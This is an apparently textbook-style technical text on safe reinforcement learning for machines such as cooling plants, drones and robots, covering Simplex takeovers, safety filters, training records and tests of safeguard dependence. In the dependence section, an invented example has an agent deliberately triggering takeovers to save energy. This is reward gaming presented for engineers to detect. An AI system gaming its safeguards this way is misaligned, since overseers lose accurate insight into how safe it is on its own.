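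An unlatched system with a trigger of 24.5 can fail when the air is close to that temperature. Suppose readings one minute apart are 24.4, 24.6, 24.4, 24.6, 24.3 and 24.5. Control switches between controllers five times in five minutes, and the contingency controller never runs for the four minutes it needs to stop a rise.

A return threshold with a waiting time prevents this. Suppose the agent gets control back only after the air has stayed below 23.0 degrees for 15 minutes, with the timer restarting whenever a reading reaches 23.0. The same six readings then cause one takeover and no return. The waiting time also keeps a brief dip, such as one caused by cold air from an open door, from ending the takeover early.

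These two settings limit how often takeovers can happen. After a return, the air takes 3 minutes to warm from 23.0 to 24.5 at the fastest rate. With the 15-minute wait, successive takeovers are at least 18 minutes apart.

Temperature alone doesn't show whether the agent is ready to resume control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) permits the switch back only if the system is safe and stable. It also makes sense to have the agent propose commands for a while before any are executed. If it still proposes almost no cooling, giving it control would lead to another takeover.

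### Switching late or correcting continuously

A projection filter never takes control away from the agent entirely. Hobbs and colleagues compare filters with Simplex switching on a simulated object that starts 1.75 units from a wall. The object can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit per second squared, and its primary controller always commands full acceleration towards the wall.

The Simplex system lets it accelerate until it has just enough room to stop. This happens halfway, at 0.875 units, when the speed is about 1.3 units per second. The contingency controller then brakes at full strength.

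The filter applies a barrier condition. With a linear barrier term, distance $d$ to the wall, speed $v$ and acceleration $u$, this becomes

$$-2v(1+u) + k\,(2d - v^2) \ge 0$$

where the engineer chooses $k$. With $k = 1$, the filter starts reducing the acceleration after only 0.22 units, at about half the speed at which the Simplex system switches. With $k = 10$, it waits until 0.75 units and then acts more abruptly. The choice of $k$ therefore moves the filter between early, gentle correction and something close to a late switch.

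Researchers disagree about which method causes *chatter*, the rapid back-and-forth in commands that wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and describe filter commands as smooth. Jäger and colleagues report that filters chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region turn constraints on and off. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in a clean simulation may chatter when sensors are noisy. The waiting time in a latched switch is a simple fix, while a filter needs a more gradual constraint or smoother measurements.

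*Blending* mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the contingency controller more weight as danger approaches. This avoids sudden changes, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the agent steers left around an obstacle and the contingency controller steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight into it.

Filters and takeovers work well together. A filter can make frequent small corrections without interrupting the agent's work, but it leaves a malfunctioning agent in control. The filter's calculation may also have no solution, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller for that case.

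### Choosing the safe state

The controller that takes over should bring the machine to a state in which it can remain safely without the agent. For some machines, this state is a motion rather than a position. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling in clear air and a spacecraft in an orbit where it can't hit its neighbour.

The controller that takes over a robot arm can usually just stop it. It should hold the arm in position or apply the brakes, because cutting the motor power may let the arm fall under its own weight. If the arm has pinned someone against a table, however, the controller needs to back it away.

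A balancing robot falls if it stops, so its contingency controller has to keep it balanced. Nesti and colleagues built one for a pendulum that must stay upright on a rotating arm. Their contingency controller is a conventional balancing controller, which can recover the pendulum only from a limited range of positions and speeds. The monitor uses an ellipsoid that fits inside this range to switch to that controller before the pendulum leaves the range.

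A simple controller may not be enough for a legged robot. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots play a game in which a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They trained the fallback policy itself with reinforcement learning, against a simulated opponent that tried to make it fail. With this safeguard, the robots won more simulated games than robots trained with any of eight other safe-learning methods, and one robot played against a person. These results are good evidence of the robots' skill, but a learned fallback lacks the simplicity that made the original Simplex design easy to verify.

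Designers can use a complex backup controller by verifying each plan it proposes instead of the controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which the backup controller proposes a complete route to a safe state, and a separate monitor checks that route in simulation. If the backup fails to find a new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the accuracy of its model, so the backup can be a neural network.

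A cooling plant or power grid has to keep running, because servers keep giving off heat and customers keep using electricity. Its contingency controller therefore takes over the whole job, as the conventional rules do when operators leave AI control in Google's data centres. Freezing the agent's last settings avoids sudden changes, but it can work for a few minutes at most. Two pumps that are enough at night may be too few at noon, and fixed generator outputs stop matching demand as soon as demand changes.

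The takeover can also cause harm. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. A robot attached to another machine needs a similar lockout, because a sudden movement could damage both. Starting all of a plant's pumps at once might overload its power supply, so the contingency controller may have to start them one after another.

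### How takeovers fail

The monitor needs its own sensor and a check that readings are plausible. If it shares a thermometer with the agent and that thermometer sticks at 22 degrees, the agent reduces the cooling because the hall appears cool, and the monitor detects nothing wrong. The F-16 system stays inactive when its data are faulty, because with a false reading of its orientation it might pull the aircraft down instead of up. In a plant with a trusted contingency controller, however, that controller should usually take over when the sensors disagree. This works only if it can run without the suspect sensor, for instance by turning the cooling up to a fixed high setting.

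A trigger that was correct at installation can become too high as equipment ages, so the controller takes over too late. If a dirty heat exchanger lengthens the response from 4 minutes to 6, a takeover at 25.0 degrees lets the air reach 28.0.

**Unsuitable conditions.** A plant may change while the agent is running it. If the agent's efficiency lets the owner add more servers, the old rule-based controller may no longer be able to cool the hall. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard, gives a useful rule. Wherever the complex controller operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must add it or keep the complex controller out of those conditions. Jäger and colleagues cover more conditions by switching between several contingency controllers,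 each with its own safe region.

**Lost communication.** When an agent runs in the cloud and the connection fails, its last command may stay in force. If commands are due every five minutes and the contingency controller waits for two to be missed, the air would warm by 5 degrees before it takes over. The agent's computer should send a "heartbeat" signal, perhaps every 10 seconds, and the contingency controller should take over after three misses. The contingency controller must run on site. Commands also need time stamps so that the plant can reject old ones that arrive when the connection returns.

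**Repeated switching.** *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a simulated robot with a target on the far side of an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot towards the target and the recovery policy drives it back, so it moves back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone. This can happen even after both policies have finished training. A waiting time before the agent regains control slows the cycle but doesn't end it, so the software should also stop returning control to the agent after, say, three takeovers in a day, until a person has found the cause.

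**Unpractised operators.** When the agent and the contingency controller both fail, operators have to run the plant by hand, and they may be slow to do so if they have only watched it for a year. To help them, the contingency controller should run the plant in a way they recognise, and an alarm should tell them when a takeover starts and ends. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked the F-16 system's recovery manoeuvre partly because it matched their own training.

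Each failure leaves signs that engineers can look for, and a drill can expose it before an emergency does:

| Failure | Sign | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | A reading stays constant while others change | Freeze the reading that the agent uses and check that the monitor responds |
| Late takeover | Peak temperatures after takeovers creep towards the limit | Force a takeover at full load and time how long the rise continues |
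| Unsuitable conditions | The contingency controller runs at full power and the hall still warms | Run it alone on a hot day with one chiller switched off |
| Lost communication | Commands arrive late or stop changing | Disconnect the network cable, then reconnect it with old commands waiting |
| Repeated switching | Many takeovers, each soon after a return | Replace the agent with a script that always requests the least cooling |
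| Unpractised operators | Slow responses, or restarts of the agent without a diagnosis | Give an operator manual control during a normal shift and time the first correct action |

Drills on a live plant need an extra safety margin. During a drill, engineers can lower the trigger and return thresholds by 3 degrees, so that a successful takeover should keep the air below 24 degrees. If the takeover comes late, the air can rise another 3 degrees before it reaches the real limit.

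### Standards

The standard that deals most directly with this design comes from aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) covers run-time assurance for functions that developers can't certify by traditional methods. ASTM published it in July 2021, and it is still active. The committee wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

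F3269 sets requirements for four components. An *input manager* checks incoming data, a *safety monitor* looks for misbehaviour, a *switch* changes the source of commands, and one or more *recovery functions* keep the aircraft safe. Developers must derive requirements for their own system from the standard, include them in the specification of the larger system, then verify and validate them. A safety assessment determines how rigorous the evidence for each component must be.

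Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the 2021 edition, explain that a complex function whose failure could endanger the aircraft would normally need the highest level of assurance. Under the draft, the monitor, switch and recovery function needed that level instead. The draft also required the monitor to give the switch one unambiguous choice, even when several monitors disagreed. It told designers to consider how to avoid rapid switching but did not prescribe a method, so designers must still choose numbers such as the 15-minute wait.

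The standard is partly meant to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This helps when engineers may retrain an agent many times, and it is close to what Sha and colleagues wanted for factories in 1995. The coverage rule still applies, so if a retrained agent runs the machine in new conditions, the monitor and recovery function must work in those conditions too.

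F3269 doesn't cover factory robots or cooling plants. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Machinery Regulation, which is law, also applies to machines sold in the European Union.

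## Training while actions are being blocked

A safeguard can protect a machine from an agent both during training and afterward. But whenever the safeguard changes a command, the machine executes a different action from the one the agent proposed, and engineers have to decide which of the two the agent should learn from. The wrong choice doesn't make the machine less safe, but the agent may learn slowly or keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely.

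### Four records of one step

After each step, the learning software stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose an agent sets the speed of a hypothetical cart that must not exceed 1.0 metre per second. It proposes 1.2, a filter sends 1.0, and the cart earns a reward of 5. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record such a step, shown here with a penalty of 1 for a blocked proposal:

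| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.2 | 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 1.2 | 4 |
| Executed action | 1.0 | 5 |
| Both | 1.2, and separately 1.0 | 4, and separately 5 |

The next state is the same in every record because the cart actually drove at 1.0. If the filter leaves a proposal unchanged, all four methods store the same record.

A proposed-action record describes the cart and filter together. It shows that proposing 1.2 in this state leads to a reward of 5, which is true as long as the filter is in place. An executed-action record describes the cart alone, so it stays true even if engineers later change the filter.

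### Off-policy and on-policy learning

Off-policy methods suit records of executed actions because they estimate an action's value regardless of what chose it. Many train an *actor* network, which is the policy, and a *critic* network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, since it would otherwise attribute results to actions the machine never performed. That is the safer default, but records of proposed actions are also valid here. Krasowski and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Q-learning works with them without modification, because the agent is learning to control a cart with a filter attached.

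A critic trained on executed actions has no data on speeds above 1.0, as in masked Q-learning, and if it overestimates their value, the actor may learn to propose them. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) addresses this by training the critic on executed actions and adding a separate penalty to the actor's update when the actor proposes something the filter would reject, leaving the reward unchanged. In simulation, the agent balanced a pole on a cart without violations and received at least as much reward as an agent with no filter. The filter was less effective on simulated running robots, mainly because its model of the motion was too crude.

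On-policy methods have a more basic problem with executed actions, which the equal-return check from the section on masks makes visible. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a bell curve with its centre $\mu$ at 1.0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, and every speed earns a return of 5, so the updates should average to zero. Each stored action $a$ changes the centre in proportion to

$$G\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

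where $G$ is the return. With proposed-action records, speeds above and below 1.0 cancel out. With executed-action records, the software stores every proposal above 1.0 as exactly 1.0, which contributes nothing, while the slower half still pulls the centre down. The average update is about −10 instead of zero. If the returns were negative, the same error would push the policy over the limit.

Subtracting an average return removes this bias, but large changes to a command still cause trouble. If a filter replaces 1.2 with a randomly chosen permitted speed of 0.2, the stored action lies four standard deviations from the centre. For the same return, it moves the policy four times as far as an action one standard deviation away would. In PPO, if the software stored the probability of 1.2 but now computes that of 0.2, the probability ratio starts at about 0.0006 instead of 1.

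When an action mask is applied to a list, the proposed action and the executed one are always the same, so there is no question of which to store. A continuous mask alters almost every output. The software should store the network's output before rescaling, because that is the value sampled from the policy. In the earlier joint example, it would store the output of 1/3, not the resulting acceleration of −161.

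### Why a blocked proposal carries little information

As with the clipped joint accelerations earlier, an agent behind a projection filter can't distinguish a proposal slightly over the limit from one far over it, because 1.2 and 3.0 both become 1.0 and both earn a reward of 5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A fixed fallback command makes it worse, because every forbidden proposal then leads to the same action, whichever limit it broke. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that an agent in this position gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

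With a constant penalty, the agent can learn that permitted proposals are better than forbidden ones. This doesn't help much if nearly all the proposals are forbidden, since they all receive the same penalty. A penalty proportional to the correction is smaller for proposals closer to the limit, so the agent can learn which way to change them. If the limit is 1.0 metre per second and the penalty is 5 units of reward per metre per second of correction, a proposal of 1.2 loses 1 unit and a proposal of 3.0 loses 10. According to Markgraf and colleagues, proportional penalties often worked better in earlier experiments than constant ones or none.

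Another approach builds the projection into the policy network and sends the learning signal back through it. This makes aliasing more severe. When a proposal rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the output stays at 1.0, so the derivative is zero and the policy doesn't change. When the filter is outside the network, the critic's estimates partly reduce this problem. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm with the built-in projection, but that adding a penalty on the correction could make it perform as well as the external filter or better. The built-in version also takes more computation and requires a projection that the software can differentiate.

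### The first broad comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records and safeguards on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They tested on-policy PPO, with continuous and with discrete actions, and the off-policy methods TD3, SAC and DQN. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, and all the safeguards used the same control-invariant set. No safeguard allowed a violation. Without one, the trained drone agents using TD3, SAC or continuous PPO had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96.

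Replacing a blocked action with a random permitted one gave the highest reward on average, ahead of projection and masking. The continuous mask was the simple kind that needs a box-shaped set of permitted actions, which worked poorly for the drone with some algorithms. With TD3, however, the mask outperformed every other safeguard.

A constant penalty for interventions gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate when averaged over the algorithms, with both replacement and projection, but the results for individual algorithms are less uniform. The next table shows results for the drone task with random replacement. Each cell gives the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the safeguard intervened after training.

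| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
| Proposed with penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
| Executed | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% | −0.16, 5% |

PPO failed when the training data recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one. The software credited each result to the substitute action, so PPO probably never learned to stop proposing the original. The discrete column shows that choosing from a list of actions does not prevent this failure when a filter, rather than a mask, enforces the limit. For TD3 and SAC, it hardly mattered which action was recorded, and the penalty did not help.

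Recording the executed action harmed training less with projection, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to projection making smaller changes to the proposed actions. The policy might itself have chosen an action close to the one it proposed. But with projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, and a few blocked proposals in a row could push the drone into states where very few actions were still permitted.

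The tasks are small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the drone, and neither experiment used hardware. Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to carry over to complicated machines because engineers often describe these with a simple model plus a bounded disturbance. That is plausible for the safety result, which follows from a proof, but much less certain for the ranking of the safeguards. Their method of computing the permitted actions also takes too much computation when there are more variables. They warn that a penalty can backfire if the agent finds a way to avoid it without doing the task.

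### Filtering a drone's training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, looked more closely at PPO with a predictive safety filter. They changed ordinary training in three ways: the filter corrected every command, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the correction from the reward, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The last change rules out starting states like that of the earlier joint at 85 degrees, which was within its limit but moving too fast to stop before reaching it.

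In the main simulation, a small Crazyflie drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The maximum return was 250. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting points with the filter on. The third column below measures how abruptly the drone's commands changed.

| Training | Return | Change in commands | Training steps with a violation |
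|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the filter was deliberately allowed to exceed its limits slightly when it had no other solution. With a weight of 1, the agent trained with the filter earned a return only 2% higher than the best agent trained without it, a difference well within the spread between runs.

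The penalty weight trades smoothness against return. With a weight of 0.1, the agent still issued commands that the filter had to override, and its commands were jerky. With a weight of 100, it flew smoothly but lost most of the gain in return, presumably because it stayed too far from the limits.

Agents trained with filtered actions and safe starting states also needed about 40% as many steps as ordinary training to pass a return of 200. But each step took roughly five times as long to compute, so training would take about twice as long in this simulator. Trading more computing time for fewer steps is worthwhile mainly when steps are expensive, as they are on real equipment.

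The trained policies then each flew a real Crazyflie five times on a longer course with a maximum return of 375. The agent with a weight of 1 scored 316.1, 20% more than the 263.5 scored by the agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. But an agent trained with only a penalty for violations scored 311.7 and gave smoother commands, so most of the gain didn't require a filter during training. The filter's advantage is that it makes training on a physical machine conceivable, though all the training here took place in simulation.

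### Training through a filter on task reward alone

Two systems from 2026 train a policy with a safety filter active and do not penalize it for interventions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid with 29 joints that must keep its whole body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. Nobody has a formula for the safe states of such a robot, so *FAITH* trains one network to predict the worst intrusion that could follow an action, and another to correct proposed actions as little as possible while keeping the predicted intrusion acceptable. The task policy learns with PPO from the actions it proposed, so the filter is in effect part of the robot it learns to control.

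In a simulated walking task, the robot stayed out of the region it had to avoid in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with only 80.4% for a policy with no filter, and it kept 97% of that policy's return. A conventional barrier filter on the robot's walking speed also reached 99.95% but had a lower return.

A second task began with a push strong enough that the robot sometimes could not both stay upright and stay clear of the region. The full system learned to fall away from it. It was safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier filter, but it earned a lower return because it gave up its balance more readily.

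On a simulated car task, a task policy trained and tested with the filter had an average return of 19.2, and 100% of its runs were safe. When the policy was trained without the filter but still tested with it, the average return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell to 98.4%. The experiment used three seeds.

FAITH's filter learns partly from unsafe states reached in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues state that approximation errors leave it without a formal guarantee, so FAITH is not a method for safe training on a real robot. They demonstrated the policies on a physical humanoid, with boxes standing in for a person, but did not measure how often it failed.

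Wu and colleagues, whose four-legged robots came up earlier, train the filter first, then hold it fixed while they train the task policy through it. They build on a proof by Oh and colleagues that a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower the best achievable return.

In their most useful comparison, they added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. In a symmetric game, where each robot tried to reach the other's end of the field first, this raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a game with an attacker and a defender, three of the four rival policies won less often with the filter added. One policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while the policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of the time. The rivals kept choosing unsafe moves, and each correction interrupted their play.

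This is good evidence that a policy should train with the filter it will use later. In the symmetric game, though, the robot trained through the filter still committed a violation in 10% of games. In physical trials against a person, ten in each role, it succeeded in 70% and was safe in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. The rival policies in those trials had no filter, so the trials can't separate the benefit of training through the filter from the benefit of simply having one.

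### Whether to add a safety term to the reward

Zhang and colleagues argue against a safety term because it requires one policy to balance two conflicting goals. The agent can still violate safety limits if the penalty is small, and it becomes overly cautious if the penalty is large. They prefer to use the policy only for the task and leave safety to the filter.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a safety reward. The reward falls when a proposed action breaks the filter's condition, and falls further the more the filter changes the action. In a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts, agents trained with both succeeded in 99.0% of layouts, compared with 98.8% for agents trained with the filter alone, a difference of two layouts. Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter after training because a humanoid has noisy sensors and little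 computing time to spare. Once the filter was off, the safety reward made a large difference.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different plans for the finished agent. Zhang's and Wu's experiments also leave open whether adding a penalty to filtered training would do harm. The penalised agents that Zhang and colleagues compared with FAITH trained without a filter, and those in Wu's comparison got a filter only after training. Neither paper added a penalty to its own method, so the results show only that an agent can learn well without one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did test a penalty on top of filtered training and found that it helped when its weight was right.

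A task-only reward is probably better to start with when the filter will stay in place and simulated experience is plentiful. Wu and colleagues, for example, ran 8,192 simulations in parallel. When trials are few, a proportional penalty is worth the effort of tuning, because the agent learns something from every blocked action.

A newer alternative is to train the policy to imitate the safety filter. Filtered training rarely visits dangerous states, so the policy learns little about them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) addresses this by adding artificial states in which robots are close to a wall or to one another and moving closer. In each state, the filter corrects a simple goal-seeking command, and the policy learns to copy the result. No robot carries out the command, so this extra training causes no collisions.

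### Choosing a record

The type of safeguard settles some cases, and the learning algorithm settles the rest:

1. If a mask removes actions from a list, store the chosen action and the mask.
2. If a continuous mask rescales the agent's output, store the output before rescaling.
3. If a filter changes commands and the algorithm is on-policy, store the proposed action. Add a penalty proportional to the correction if interventions remain frequent or the agent will later run without the filter.
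4. If a filter changes commands and the algorithm is off-policy, store the executed action. If the actor keeps proposing forbidden actions, penalise them in its own update.
5. If a contingency controller takes over for many steps, leave those steps out of on-policy updates. Off-policy methods can use them. Zhang and colleagues divide their data this way, using runs by their backup controller to train the filter but never the PPO policy.

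In the last case, the agent's final step before the takeover still needs a value that reflects what happened afterwards. Otherwise the agent won't learn that it caused the takeover.

The return alone can hide a wrong choice, so engineers should also log the intervention rate and the average size of the corrections. An intervention rate that stays high during PPO training suggests the software is storing executed actions, as in the 86% result above. If the corrections keep growing while the return stays flat, the proposals are drifting further outside the limits because they all earn the same reward. A proportional penalty should bring them back.

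If interventions are rare and the return is low, the penalty may be so heavy that the agent avoids limits it needs to approach. Engineers can test this quickly by reducing the penalty weight tenfold. In an off-policy method, they can also compare the critic's values for blocked proposals with the returns the machine has earned. Values well above any real return mean that the actor is following the critic's untested estimates.

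## Testing whether the agent depends on its safeguards

An agent that trains behind a safeguard can earn a high return without ever learning where the limits are. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, warn that a learned controller needs to be aware of its constraints, because training may otherwise find solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". Such an agent is *dependent*, meaning that it performs well or safely only while its safeguard is active. Its return and violation count can both look excellent while the safeguard is on, so engineers have to test for dependence by switching the safeguard off in a simulator.

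### How reward produces a dependent policy

In an invented example, an agent cools a server hall, and its reward is minus the energy used. Steady cooling uses 2 units a minute, or 30 every 15 minutes. The agent could instead turn the cooling almost off, using 0.5 units a minute, until the contingency controller takes over after ten minutes. The controller then uses 4 units a minute for five minutes to bring the temperature back down. This uses 25 units in total, so an agent that maximises return will cause a takeover every 15 minutes. The hall never overheats, so no violation ever lowers the reward. Discounting makes the plan even more attractive, because the heaviest energy use comes last.

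An agent can also come to depend on its safeguards without gaining anything from them, because forbidden and borderline proposed actions earn the same reward behind a projection filter. The agent also gets no practice at returning to safe states, because it never leaves them.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not test a watchdog, but they did measure what happens when the reward leaves out the limits. They trained agents with two algorithms on four simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk, and counted violations of each constraint separately. The agents ignored the constraints, and the violations were unevenly spread over an episode. On the cart, for example, they were more frequent while it swung back and forth. The next experiment used a mixed reward,

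$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$$

where $r_b$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step. Violations fell quickly as $\alpha$ rose, but a large $\alpha$ spoiled performance on the task.

### The 880-agent study

Hamilton and colleagues ran the most thorough test of dependence so far. They trained 880 agents in simulation, ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, using the on-policy algorithm PPO and the off-policy algorithm SAC. They then tested every agent 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off.

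One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The others were to dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The approaching spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Arriving at 0.24 metres per second counted as a crash, so the safeguard alone could not guarantee a successful docking.

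There were five ways of training. Two had no safeguard, one of them with a penalty for violations. The other three had a safeguard, either with no penalty, with a penalty for each intervention, or with the executed action stored in place of the proposed one. These are the success rates for PPO agents whose safeguard simulated a backup controller and handed control to it when necessary:

| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, safeguard on | Success, safeguard off |
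|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The pendulum agents in the table showed no dependence on the safeguard. They had learned to balance so well that it never intervened in the final tests. PPO agents that trained on executed actions did depend on it, even on this easy task. They lasted the full 200 steps with the safeguard on, when it intervened about 28 times per episode, but only 65 steps on average with it off.

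In 2D docking, removing the safeguard cut the unpenalised agents' success rate by almost two thirds. In 3D docking, the penalised agents did as well without the safeguard as with it. The unpenalised 3D agents' success rate fell only slightly, but they had succeeded only half the time with the safeguard, and without it they broke the speed limit on about 70% of steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results support this only weakly, because SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a safeguard, so their success rate could barely fall when it was turned off. The SAC agents' returns did fall sharply in many of the set-ups when the safeguard was turned off.

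### Agents that never had a safeguard

As a control, the study also tested PPO agents that had trained for 2D docking with no safeguard and no penalty. They too did much better when the same takeover safeguard was added for the test, succeeding in 73% of runs with it and 27% without. These agents had never trained with the safeguard, so they cannot have learned to rely on it; their reward simply contained nothing about the speed limit.

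Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no safeguard succeeded in 91% of runs when tested with the safeguard and 93% when tested without it. A gap between the two tests shows that an agent depends on its safeguard, but not that training with the safeguard caused the dependence. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend a violation penalty and no safeguard when violations during training are harmless, and a safeguard with an intervention penalty when they are harmful.

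### Chance differences between seeds

An agent's random seed affects its initial network weights and the order in which it explores. Hamilton and colleagues say the seed partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent on its safeguard, and they cite the larger standard deviations in the tests without a safeguard as evidence.

When each run counts as 1 or 0, the standard deviation over all runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it can't show whether some agents are better than others. For $p = 0.34$ it is 0.47, the published figure. It would be the same whether all ten agents succeeded a third of the time or three or four always succeeded and the rest always failed. Engineers would need separate results for each seed to tell these cases apart and, in the second case, keep the good agents.

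The claim is still very likely right, and other numbers in the paper support it better. The control group with no safeguard and no penalty appears four times for 2D docking, once beside each safeguard design. Its success rates without a safeguard were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20, although the training conditions seem to have been the same each time. If groups of ten agents can differ this much by chance, the rise from 0.34 to 0.46 with an intervention penalty may also be due to chance. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is much more reliable because it compares the same agents with the safeguard on and off.

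### The effect of the safeguard's design

Hamilton and colleagues compared four designs. Each used either a takeover or a projection filter, and judged safety either from a set worked out in advance or by simulating the backup. The results for PPO in 2D docking varied widely. The last column is calculated from the paper's average violations and episode lengths.

| Safeguard in training | Intervention penalty | Success, on | Success, off | Steps over the limit, off |
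|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, set from advance analysis | No | 0.85 | 0.83 | 67% |
| Takeover, set from advance analysis | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.2% |
| Takeover, simulated backup | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 84% |
| Takeover, simulated backup | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Filter, set from advance analysis | No | 0.96 | 0.23 | 92% |
| Filter, set from advance analysis | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 39% |
| Filter, simulated backup | No | 0.96 | 0.19 | 93% |
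| Filter, simulated backup | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 | 43% |

The agents in the top row finished the task, but they were speeding for two thirds of the approach and slowed down only at the end. A test that records only task success would classify them as independent of their safeguards.

Hamilton and colleagues prefer takeovers based on a set worked out in advance. They argue that a takeover leaves the agent free until the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied experience than it would with a filter, which steers it away from the limit early. This argument fits the top two rows but not the next two, where a takeover with a simulated backup did badly even with a penalty.

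The size of the penalty may explain more. The penalty was only 0.001 for each intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Penalised agents with the simulated-backup takeover still caused 108 interventions per run, for a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The takeover based on advance analysis seems to have let the craft go slightly over the limit, since unpenalised agents scored −22.5 with it switched on, compared with 2.0 for the simulated backup. Its penalised agents therefore probably received the speeding penalty during training as well as the intervention penalty. If so, part of this design's advantage came from the safeguard's failure to fully enforce the limit. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to later work.

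### Results from navigation and a game

In other experiments, too, agents trained with a safeguard but no penalty tended to depend on it. In the navigation task described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that agents trained with only a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. The latter figure is lower than the 51.4% for agents trained with no safety measures, which had experienced collisions during training.

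Training with a safety reward as well as the filter raised the result to 92.7% when the filter was removed for testing. But agents trained with the reward alone reached 91.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the reward. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the motion, where agents trained with both reached 91.7%, against 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the reward alone cannot do. Yang and colleagues then ran policies trained with both on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs with steps up to 0.3 metres high, though they give no success rate.

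A penalty does not always help this much. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a two-player version of the game Snake with a mask that blocks turns likely to end in a collision within the next 15 steps. In 1,000 games played without the mask, an agent trained without it won 870, while an agent trained with it won 698. Two agents trained with both the mask and a penalty of 100 points for each blocked move, the same as for losing the game, won 776 and 741. The penalty may have helped less here because it applies to moves that might cause a collision many steps later, so the agent never sees the collision and finds it harder to learn what the mask is meant to prevent.

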